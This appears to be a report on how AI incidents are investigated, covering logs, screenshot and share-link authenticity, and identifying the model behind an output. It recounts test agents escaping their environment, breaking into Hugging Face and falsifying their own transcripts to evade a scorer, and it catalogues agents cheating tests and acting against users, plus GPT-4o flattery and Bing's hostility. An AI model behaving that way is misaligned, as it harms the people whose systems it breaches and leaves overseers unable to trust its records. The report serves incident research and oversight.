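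However, even complete records may not show what caused a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users. The company had all the records, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination. Supporters of logs also need the public to report incidents. One of Ezell and colleagues' own examples, an agent that left its user's computer unusable, comes from the user's post on X.

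### What the logs added in the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Few AI incidents have left such full records, and several organisations examined different parts of them. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It gives the results of six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

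| Who investigated | Main records | What the records helped to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs of its own systems | What the intruder did there, in about 17,600 reconstructed actions |
| OpenAI | Security alerts, stored files, and records of its agents | That the intruder was a group of its own agents |
| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 agent transcripts with reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up | How many agents took part, how they cooperated, and what reasons they gave |

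OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the intruder by comparing records. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. An OpenAI monitoring tool had already raised an alert about an earlier run on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the breach. It had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The companies had kept their records independently, so the match is far better evidence than either set alone.

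METR and Redwood could count about 1,200 agents that used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 that joined the attack. They could also estimate how much activity they were missing, which is impossible from screenshots alone. They drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but one miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 5%, so "about 95% or more" would be safer. The transcripts themselves held a little over 90% of the activity, because some broke off early and others had gaps.

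An earlier set of transcripts had failed the same test. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack, the outsiders could trace only three to an agent in that set. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with around 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. It estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for authors that the search had missed. The outsiders could measure the gap only because they had a second record, the message board, to check the transcripts against.

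The fuller set also revealed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which then showed results that the commands had not produced. An earlier search for deception had missed this.

Reading the transcripts also changed the account of the agents' motive. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to generate the answers. The agents seemed mainly to want to know how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's report still gives weight to the hope of finding solutions at Hugging Face. With about 700 agents involved, both accounts may be true of some of them, but only someone with the transcripts could have proposed the explanation about the scorer.

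Several things were still uncertain. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. They do not know why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contain some falsified results. Every case they found was a small and obvious experiment, but they acknowledge that successful tampering might leave no trace. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had deleted or altered messages, but they cannot rule it out.

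The record was also so large that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. One agent running the model overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators caught some of these errors, expect that they missed others, and cannot rule out that the model misled them on purpose. A study of viral posts that relies on a model's scores has a similar weakness, but these investigators could check a passage against the original log.

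### A catalogue built on disclosure

Most incidents never get this kind of attention. The June 2026 copy of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them while testing models that companies had shared with it. Another 24 come from public documents, and companies supplied the last two anonymously.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, account for 21 of the 24 entries drawn from public documents, and an OpenAI blog post accounts for the other three. Nearly half of the catalogue therefore depends on Anthropic's willingness to publish, and a company that disclosed nothing would appear only if METR had tested its models. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It warns that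 many of the public descriptions give too little detail to grade with confidence, and that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents.

METR observed that none of the agents had taken effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. A few weeks later, the agents in the Hugging Face case were falsifying tool results in their own transcripts. They experimented with this only on a small scale, but investigators can no longer assume that an agent can't tamper with its own log.

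### Who controls the records

The company that holds the log usually has an interest in what it shows. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the date range and agreed on a list of seven questions, one of which it had added. The investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with over 100 in the private version.

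Wijk and colleagues disclose these terms. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mark it. They also admit that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the text. One reader, commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and thought legislators should consider compelling companies to accept this after serious incidents.

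The results partly answer this criticism. OpenAI gave the investigators wider access when they asked for it, and the investigators published an account of motive that differed from the company's. But their evidence that the dataset was nearly complete applies only to the period and message board they examined.

Such work is also slow, even when the company cooperates. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and published its findings 36 days later. By then many people had formed their view of the incident from press coverage. Details also change when the findings are retold. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's summary for Redwood both give 7 to 13 July as the period that OpenAI allowed the outsiders to examine. The full report, which Greenblatt co-wrote, gives a start date of 26 June.

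Relatives of a dead user have less leverage than METR to obtain logs. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The estate accuses ChatGPT of reinforcing his paranoid delusions. According to Fortune (2025), the publicly available chats contain no specific discussion of Soelberg killing himself or his mother. The estate alleges that OpenAI has declined to hand over the full history, which is also reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). Outsiders can't tell whether the missing conversations would strengthen or weaken the estate's case.

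The public record of the case depends on what the press could report. The AI Incident Database describes ChatGPT as having "allegedly" reinforced delusions before the deaths. The reports attached to that entry include the Axios article, filed there as *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025).

OpenAI has relied on a complete chat history in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, accuse ChatGPT of coaching him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's reply that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that a "full reading of his chat history" showed it had not caused his death. Only someone with the history could produce that count, but it covers one type of reply, and a court would also want to know what the other replies contained.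 No log can show that ChatGPT did not cause his death.

Courts can require a company to keep and disclose its logs. In May 2025, in the copyright litigation that The New York Times and other publishers had brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order suspended the deletion of users' chats. In November she ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified logs, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) describes her refusal to reconsider.

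A sample of that size, if OpenAI drew it fairly, could show how often ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles, which no collection of striking screenshots could do. But a protective order restricts the logs to the litigation, and without users' identities they would be of little use for checking whether a particular person's screenshot was genuine. The preservation order also reduced users' privacy, because it required OpenAI to keep conversations they had tried to delete.

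### Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to record events automatically. Whether or not anyone sues, the systems' providers and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Chatbot companies, by comparison, ordinarily keep a deleted chat for about 30 days. Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the authorities.

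Most of the high-risk rules would have applied from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) dates that law to 27 July 2026. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Since August 2025, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. The third draft of the code of practice detailing this duty, which Ezell and colleagues quote, calls for a root cause analysis and for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Without logs, a company may not be able to reconstruct much of that chain. As of 2025, the EU had not explained how a company should conduct such an analysis or what information it should use.

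In the United States, the closest equivalents are state laws on frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

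These laws would not have preserved most of the exchanges behind viral posts. A general chatbot does not become a high-risk system just because millions of people use it, so the six-month rule will usually not cover a conversation about medication, for example. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on catastrophic harm and on deaths or injuries from a loss of control, so an agent wiping a customer's database would not qualify. The public will seldom see reports of the incidents that do qualify, because California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. The EU's Act also exempts research and testing on a model before its release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a similar incident in Europe might fall outside the Act.

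## Whether a screenshot or shared chat is genuine

The laws on logs do not cover most chatbot conversations, so an investigator usually starts with a screenshot or link that a user has posted. To decide whether it is genuine, the investigator has to answer four questions. Did someone alter the image? Did the AI system produce the words? Did someone use an instruction that the reader cannot see to get those words? And does the excerpt represent the whole exchange fairly?

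A screenshot can show real output and still misrepresent it. In May 2024 people posted examples of Google's search engine recommending "chlorine bleach and white vinegar" for cleaning a washing machine, a mixture that can give off chlorine gas. According to The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024), those words were in bold, followed by instructions in smaller type to clean with one and then the other. A screenshot cropped to the bold words would show real, unaltered text but misstate the advice.

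### How people fabricate a screenshot

Shayan Sardarizadeh, who reports on disinformation for BBC Monitoring, describes the main ways to fake a screenshot in a guide for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). A forger can edit an image in a photo app, fill in a form on a website that generates fake posts, or change the code of a real web page. Sardarizadeh used a generator to make a convincing fake BBC news alert announcing President Biden's resignation. His guide is about tweets, but the same methods work on a chat window.

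Web browsers include developer tools that let anyone change the text of a page as it appears on their own computer, without affecting the copy on the company's server. A forger can open a real conversation with a chatbot, type new words over its answer and take a screenshot. The fonts, spacing and logo are correct because they come from the service itself. Nobody has edited the image, so software that detects image editing will find nothing, and an expert could truthfully certify the picture as unaltered even though the chatbot never wrote the words in it.

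Farris and Nelson (2024), in *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution*, consider images made with generators and developer tools indistinguishable from screenshots of real posts. They did not test how often people can tell the difference, but a reader who has only the image has little basis for judging whether it is genuine.

A screenshot can mislead without being forged. A user can ask a chatbot to repeat a sentence, as Tay's users did, and then crop out the request. A real screenshot can also be attached to an unrelated story. The Hans India's *Moltbook’s ‘AI Uprising’ Buzz Debunked* describes a bot's claim that it had locked its owner out of his accounts. The supposed proof was an old screenshot from Yahoo.

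### What a share link proves

In their study of posts on X, Shaffer Shane and colleagues state that share links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is largely right for the text on the page. The provider's server delivers the page, so a user who edits the code in a browser changes only their own view. A working link at the provider's own address is therefore very good evidence that the system produced the words. The address matters because a forger can build a lookalike page elsewhere. A screenshot of a shared page is no better evidence than any other screenshot.

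Users who cannot edit a shared chat can still choose which parts of it to publish. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that a link can share a single response instead of the full conversation. It does not say whether the user's question appears with the response. Google lets users of its chatbot Gemini share one prompt and its answer. In either case, earlier messages that the reader cannot see may have led to a shocking reply.

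Even a link to a complete conversation can leave out the instruction that produced it. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply to every chat, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* confirms that people who open a shared link do not see them. A user could tell ChatGPT to answer any question about the weather with a threat, then ask about the weather. If the model complied, the threat would seem unprovoked to anyone who opened the link, even though the conversation was complete and unedited.

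An honest user can also publish a misleading link. ChatGPT's memory feature draws on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the user may see a list of the sources behind a personalised answer, but a shared link omits it. The list may also be incomplete, so even the user may not know everything that influenced the reply.

| Service | What a public link can show | What it leaves out | Whether the owner can withdraw it |
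|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | One response, or the conversation up to the moment of sharing or updating; sometimes images and files | Custom instructions and memory sources | Yes, by deleting the link, the chat or the account |
| Claude, consumer plans | All messages up to the moment of sharing | Attached files, and raw data from connected tools | Yes, by making the chat private |
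| Gemini | One prompt and response, or the entire chat, with uploaded images | The instructions of a "Gem" (a customised version of the chatbot), unless the user includes them | Yes; links also expire after six months by default |
| Le Chat | A copy of the conversation at the moment of sharing | Later messages | No |

The entries for Claude come from Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*. Those for Gemini come from a Google help page that still uses the old plan name Gemini Advanced, so its details may have changed since. Mistral, a French AI company, is the only one that tells users they cannot revoke access to a shared chat "at the moment" (*How do I share a conversation from le Chat?*).

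The missing files and tool data matter most when a chatbot has worked from a document. Suppose a user uploads a contract and Claude appears to misquote a clause. The link shows Claude's quotation but not the contract, so a reader cannot tell whether Claude introduced the error or copied it from the contract.

A shared chat may also leave out earlier branches of the conversation. In some chatbots, a user can edit an old message or regenerate an answer, which starts a new branch and hides the old one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages on sharing do not explain what happens to abandoned branches. If a link shows only the current branch, a user could regenerate an answer twenty times and share the worst one, and readers would assume it was the first.

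A shared link can also change or disappear after people have cited it. OpenAI lets the owner of a personal account update the snapshot behind a link, so readers who open it on different days may see different amounts of text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* states that deleting the original conversation or the whole account also removes the link. Copies may survive in the accounts of recipients who replied to the shared chat. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* warns that archive services may have saved the page, and that switching off the link does not remove those copies.

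Many failures never produce a public link. Members of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans cannot create one, and only members of the same organisation can open a link from a ChatGPT business workspace. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that screenshots can capture the work of agents outside a chatbot conversation. A failure at a company or in a programmer's terminal is therefore likely to reach the public as a screenshot.

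### Real and fabricated errors in Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google gave everyone in the United States access to AI Overviews, which puts AI-written summaries above ordinary search results. Within days, people were sharing absurd answers on social media, some real and some fabricated.

In its blog post *AI Overviews*, Google admitted several of the errors. One overview had recommended eating rocks. Almost no web pages discussed the question seriously, and Google's system had relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Another overview had recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza, advice that the Times traced to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. These two cases are well established because Google admitted the errors against its own interest and the source of the bad advice is known.

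The most notorious fake appeared to show Google suggesting a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression. The Times first treated it as real, then published a correction on 24 May, citing a Google spokeswoman who said it was forged. The same day, an X user added a note to a post containing the image. The note, preserved as Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024), says that the original poster had altered the picture, and it cites only the Times. The correction, the note and Google's statement all trace back to Google, so they count as one source rather than three. None includes a confession by the forger or an image of the real search result.

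Google also denied that other overviews were genuine, including ones about leaving dogs in cars and smoking during pregnancy. It wrote of "a very large number of faked screenshots" but gave no count. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that a few of the fakes had been widely shared. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* reported that Google called "most" of the shared screenshots fake, but Google did not write that in its post. The "very large number" could be a small share of what people posted that week.

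Google's spokeswoman, Lara Levin, also told the Times that some examples were "doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". Saying that an example couldn't be reproduced is a much weaker claim than saying it was doctored. Google was removing bad answers and made more than a dozen technical changes, so a real overview could have disappeared before anyone tried to reproduce it. Google's advice to check a suspicious screenshot by running the search oneself has the same flaw, in addition to the general problems with repeating a prompt as a test.

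The Associated Press avoided relying on a stranger's screenshot by running its own query. It asked Google which wild mushrooms to eat and showed the answer to Mary Catherine Aime, a mycologist at Purdue University. She found it mostly correct, but with omissions that could sicken or even kill somebody. The result covers only that one query.

### Moltbook and the question of who wrote a post

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. People soon shared screenshots of agents founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, shared a post that called for private spaces where humans could not watch. MIT Technology Review found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, according to Business Today (2026). Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, looked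 into other viral posts and linked two of them to people marketing AI messaging apps, according to Complex.

A real Moltbook post under an agent's name could still be a person's work, whereas finding a tweet on its author's account usually settles who published it. The Daily Dot describes an X user who published screenshots showing how he had directed his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". Researchers at the security company Wiz also found an exposed key that would have let an outsider impersonate popular agents and rewrite existing posts, Fortune (2026) reported. Even the live page was therefore unreliable evidence of what an agent had originally posted. Stewart told Fortune (2026) that the content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and something in between.

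Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by timing. Most agents on the site ran on a program called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent every four hours or more to look at the forum and decide whether to post. Ning Li, who works at Tsinghua University, reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, and that a person who told it to post would disturb the rhythm. He measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

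CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ mean interval

Suppose an agent makes five posts, with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.8, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is about 0.2. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the mean is still 4, but the standard deviation is 6 and the CoV rises to 1.5. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous.

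*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Only 9,838 accounts, fewer than one in five, had the five posts needed for classification. An earlier version, dated five days before, used less data and different rules, and its results were considerably different.

| | Version of 7 February | Version of 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the data | 91,792 | 226,938 |
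| Posts an account needed | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous (CoV below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Ambiguous | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced (CoV above 1.0) | 36.8% | 54.8% |
| Link between timing and the content or ownership of accounts | Weak but statistically significant | None found |

The last row is the most damaging to Li's method. In the first version, accounts with irregular timing were also more likely to use promotional language and to belong to Twitter accounts with no followers, which Li offered as support for the method. Both associations disappeared in the second version. Li suggests that timing, content and ownership capture different kinds of human involvement. That may be true, but the method still has less independent support than before.

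Li's main remaining check uses the shutdown after the security breach, which took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. Afterwards, people had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li expected this pattern if people were actively running those accounts. However, the 36.9% seems to come from the earlier version. With the later version's figure of 54.8%, the gap shrinks from about 51 percentage points to 33, which is still large.

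The shutdown can also distort the measure it is supposed to validate. An agent that posted every four hours for fourteen days, apart from one 48-hour gap, would have a CoV of about 1.1 and count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the gap. Often skipping posts also raises an agent's CoV. An agent that posts at random on half of its wake-ups has a CoV of about 0.7, which puts it in the ambiguous group although nobody has interfered. The 15.3% may therefore be too low.

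Regular timing does not show that an agent chose its own words. As Li acknowledges, an owner can tell an agent to promote something and let it do so on schedule. The method detects interference with an agent's posting schedule, but readers of a viral screenshot also want to know whether someone told the agent what to say.

Li also traced six viral themes to the accounts that started them, none of which was clearly autonomous. Four themes began with accounts that had irregular timing or whose themes faded sharply after the restart, one was prompted by the site's design, and one was mixed. He concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". The evidence supports the weaker claim that nobody has shown any of the six to be an agent's own idea. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days, had judged authorship "fundamentally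 ambiguous".

Very fast posting can be more informative than regular posting. *Autoreflection* (2026) examines eudaemon_0, a prominent account that produced 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. Nearly half of its comments followed the previous one within five seconds, and some pairs of comments, each at least 500 characters long, arrived within thousandths of a second of each other. No person types that fast, so software must have submitted the comments, though a person could still have chosen the topics. The account wrote mostly about trust between agents, and the agent's job was to build a security tool for its user. Moltbook had briefly suspended the account for failing the site's own test for AI authorship, which suggests that the site's verification badge was a poor guide as well.

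### Checking a post after someone has deleted it

For a public post, the usual check is to look for the original on the account that supposedly published it. If it is not there, the author may have deleted it, so the next step is to look for traces. Gizmodo's *How to Check If That 'Deleted' Tweet Is Real* recommends searching for a phrase from the screenshot in quotation marks. When its reporter did this for a deleted Elon Musk tweet, he found bots repeating the words, as well as a link to the original address, which returned an error page.

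An error page at a post's address proves little on its own, since an invented address also returns one. Other accounts repeating the post's words are better evidence, because they copied those words from somewhere. Replies are useful for the same reason, especially if they answer a specific detail of the missing post. Multiple screenshots help if different people took them, with different screen settings or at different times. Copies of the same screenshot count only once, and a reverse image search, which looks for earlier appearances of a picture online, can help show whether they are copies.

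Fact-checkers also use web archives, which save copies of public pages. Sardarizadeh considers these archives the most reliable check on deleted tweets and notes that they regularly save the pages of major accounts. A copy saved before deletion is strong evidence that the post existed, because a third party holds it.

Failing to find a copy means much less. Archives save some pages often and others never, and Gizmodo warns that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is slow to pick up recent posts. If c is the chance that an archive would have caught a real post before its deletion, then after a failed search:

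probability that the post was real = p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

Suppose an investigator thinks a post is 50% likely to be genuine, then searches the archives and doesn't find it. If archives catch one such post in ten, the failed search lowers the probability only to about 47%. If they catch 95%, it falls to about 5%. A genuine BBC news alert should leave copies in archives and a story on the BBC's website within minutes, so finding neither can expose a fake. Failing to find a tweet from an obscure account is only weak evidence that it is fake.

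Even a genuine private conversation with a chatbot has practically no chance of being in an archive. An archive could have a copy only if the user published a share link and someone saved the page while the link worked. Without such a link, the chat's absence from archives is no evidence for or against the screenshot.

The person who posted the screenshot or shared chat is often the only other source. If the chat still exists, a share link to the whole conversation is the most useful thing to request. An investigator can also ask for the poster's custom instructions, which OpenAI includes in ChatGPT data exports. Users can edit an exported file, so it is weaker evidence than a link. A refusal to share proves little, because the rest of the conversation may be private or embarrassing.

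Asking another chatbot whether a post is genuine is not a reliable check. Gizmodo describes a fake in which Musk appeared to boast about taking a colleague's wife. The forger often adds a label saying that a post has been deleted, which discourages people from looking for the original. When a user asked Grok about this post, it answered that the post had "likely existed and was deleted", partly because Musk often deletes controversial posts. Musk replied that he had never posted it. Grok had judged whether the words sounded like Musk, which is weak evidence because a competent forger imitates the person's style.

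### Research on misattributed screenshots

Computer scientists use the term "misattribution" for a screenshot that credits words to the wrong author, and some are trying to automate the search for the original. Farris and Nelson wrote a program that reads the text in a screenshot, picks out the usernames and dates, and works out which words belong to which post. An investigator needs those details to search an archive.

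They tested the program on 75 Twitter screenshots that they had labelled by hand. It classified the structure of each image, for example a single post or a conversation between several people, with an overall F1 score of 0.80. F1 combines the share of the program's answers that were right with the share of true cases that it found, and 1 is perfect. Single posts scored 0.96, but a series of posts by one author scored only 0.60. The overall score gives each of the three categories equal weight, although the series category contained only four images, so a few more examples could change the score a lot. In about 73% of the screenshots, the program matched every author, date and text correctly.

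These results measure how well the program reads a screenshot, not whether it can recognise a fake, since a forged post has a username and a date too. A system by Parikh and colleagues, which Farris and Nelson summarise, tried to detect fakes by comparing screenshots with Twitter's database, and was right about 83% of the time on a set of 100. But it could not check a tweet that was no longer live, and Twitter has since closed the free public access it relied on. Another project at Old Dominion University, by Bradford and Nelson, searches the web, fact-checking sites and a collection of politicians' deleted tweets. They found that searching for the first 50 characters of a tweet works best.

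All of these tools are designed for posts that were once public and had a named author, so they are of little use for a private chat with a bot.

### How much weight to give a developer's denial

When outsiders cannot find an original, the developer may be the only party able to check, because it may still have the log. But it also has a reason to want the screenshot to be fake. Willison says in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search* that he has heard providers talk internally about "screenshot attacks", meaning bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing picture. This is hearsay, but it fits the incentive, since a developer harmed mainly by a picture can undo much of the harm by casting doubt on it.

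A denial deserves more weight when it is specific enough for someone to refute. Google named particular overviews that it said had never appeared, and a user with a screen recording of one could have embarrassed it. Google also admitted that the rocks and glue answers were real, which makes its denial of the Golden Gate answer more believable. But it did not explain how it knew. To be sure that no user had ever seen these overviews, it would have needed to search a record of everything the feature had generated, and it did not claim to have done so.

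The person who posted the screenshot may also have something to gain, such as followers or an advantage in a legal claim, so neither their word nor the company's is enough to establish whether it is genuine. The accused company controls the shared page, so a user with a working share link can refute a false denial only if an archive or another reader has saved a copy.

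## Which model produced the output

A working share link can confirm what a chatbot wrote, but the page often gives the product name without the model version. If an investigator attributes a failure to the wrong version, that version looks worse than it was and the fault in the other goes unnoticed.

Records of viral posts often leave out the model version. The main table in the study of X by Shaffer Shane and colleagues describes 26 different incidents, and only two descriptions give a version (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Thinking). The rest name at most a product, a tool or a company, and several mention only "an AI agent". Google released Gemini 3 Pro and then Gemini 3.1 Pro during the five months of the study, so "Gemini" in a post from late February 2026 could mean either.

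### What a product name leaves out

Developers can change a model without changing its name. In April 2025, for example, an update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, but the model was still called GPT-4o. Screenshots from the week before and the week after would carry the same label but show output from different models.

A service can also route requests automatically, sending easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a larger one, so two answers in the same conversation may come from different models. It can also fall back to another model when the first is overloaded, the user has reached a limit, or a safety filter has blocked the request. If the substitute is weaker, it may make a mistake that the advertised model would have avoided.

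The system prompt makes a model harder to identify, since one model can behave very differently under two sets of instructions. Third-party tools make it harder still, because their names may have nothing to do with the model inside. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach (2026) describes keeping Anthropic's programming tool but using the routing service OpenRouter to send his prompts to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A screenshot would have shown Claude Code, although no Claude model was answering. He also found Kimi K3 slow at first, while outside measurements put it slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in output speed, so a user's impression of a model's speed is a poor guide to its identity.

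Even a tool maker's own model may be built on another company's model. In March 2026 the programming tool Cursor launched Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that a Cursor employee said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot confirmed the connection and said Cursor used the model through a third company, Fireworks AI. If Composer 2 deleted someone's files, the cause could lie in Moonshot's base model, Cursor's further training or the tool running the model.

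| Source of ambiguity | What an investigator needs to know | Whether a screenshot can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent update | The exact model version and the time of the exchange | Seldom the version; sometimes the date |
| Automatic routing | Which model answered each message | Rarely; a label may show the user's choice and not the model that answered |
| Fallback | Whether the service switched models, when and why | Only if the interface displayed a notice and the user kept it in the picture |
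| System prompt | The full instructions in force at the time | No; a chatbot may recite them on request, but the recital can be wrong |
| Third-party tool | The model in the tool's settings, and the company hosting it | The tool's name, and the model only if the interface displays it |

### Bing Chat

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Within days users were posting conversations in which it quarrelled with them. In the best-known exchange, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was really Sydney (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Fortune).

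Users could see the names Bing and Sydney, but neither identified a model. According to Neowin (2023), Microsoft would say only that the chatbot used its own Prometheus model and a "next-generation" model from OpenAI. Many outsiders correctly guessed that this was GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft did not confirm it until 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. GeekWire wrote that people had "largely assumed but never confirmed" it.

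The confirmation was inexact, and it survives in two versions. GeekWire quotes the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi telling people who had used the preview "in the last five weeks" that they had already experienced "an early version" of GPT-4. A copy of his announcement, *Confirmed*, on a Windows forum instead has "the last six weeks" and "an early look at the power" of the model. Launch day was five weeks before 14 March, but six weeks before was 31 January, a week earlier. Microsoft may have revised the text. The forum copy adds that Microsoft had customised GPT-4 for search.

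A record that attributes Sydney's outbursts to "GPT-4" therefore names the right family but not the exact system. Anyone who tried to reproduce them with the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March would have been testing a different system. Even that test is no longer possible through OpenAI's API, which dropped GPT-4 in October 2026.

In February 2023, Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, drew attention to a Microsoft support forum thread dated 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. A user in India complained that a new Bing chat mode was rude and pasted in some of its replies, including "I am perfect and superior." The bot also kept returning to a fictional battle between its creator and someone called Sophia. Fortune could not confirm that the exchange was authentic. The forum has since gone offline, and an archived copy preserves the complaint but does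 not prove that Bing wrote the replies.

If the exchange is genuine, Sydney was hostile more than two months before the public launch, and Microsoft had a complaint about it on its own website. But the exchange doesn't identify the model. Microsoft told Futurism in February 2023 that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on "earlier models". According to Semafor, Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year. The article *Sydney (Microsoft)* on Kris Yotam's wiki traces the name to experiments in India in late 2020 and dates the first tests with an early GPT-4 to the winter of 2022, close to the date of the complaint.

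Microsoft's later statements make GPT-4 a likelier source. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet retelling a New Yorker investigation, reports that a Microsoft spokesman first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, and that the company later confirmed they had. But this user may not have been in a test that used GPT-4. The resemblance between the November and February outputs could come from a shared model, similar instructions for the Sydney character, or both.

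### Grok in July 2025

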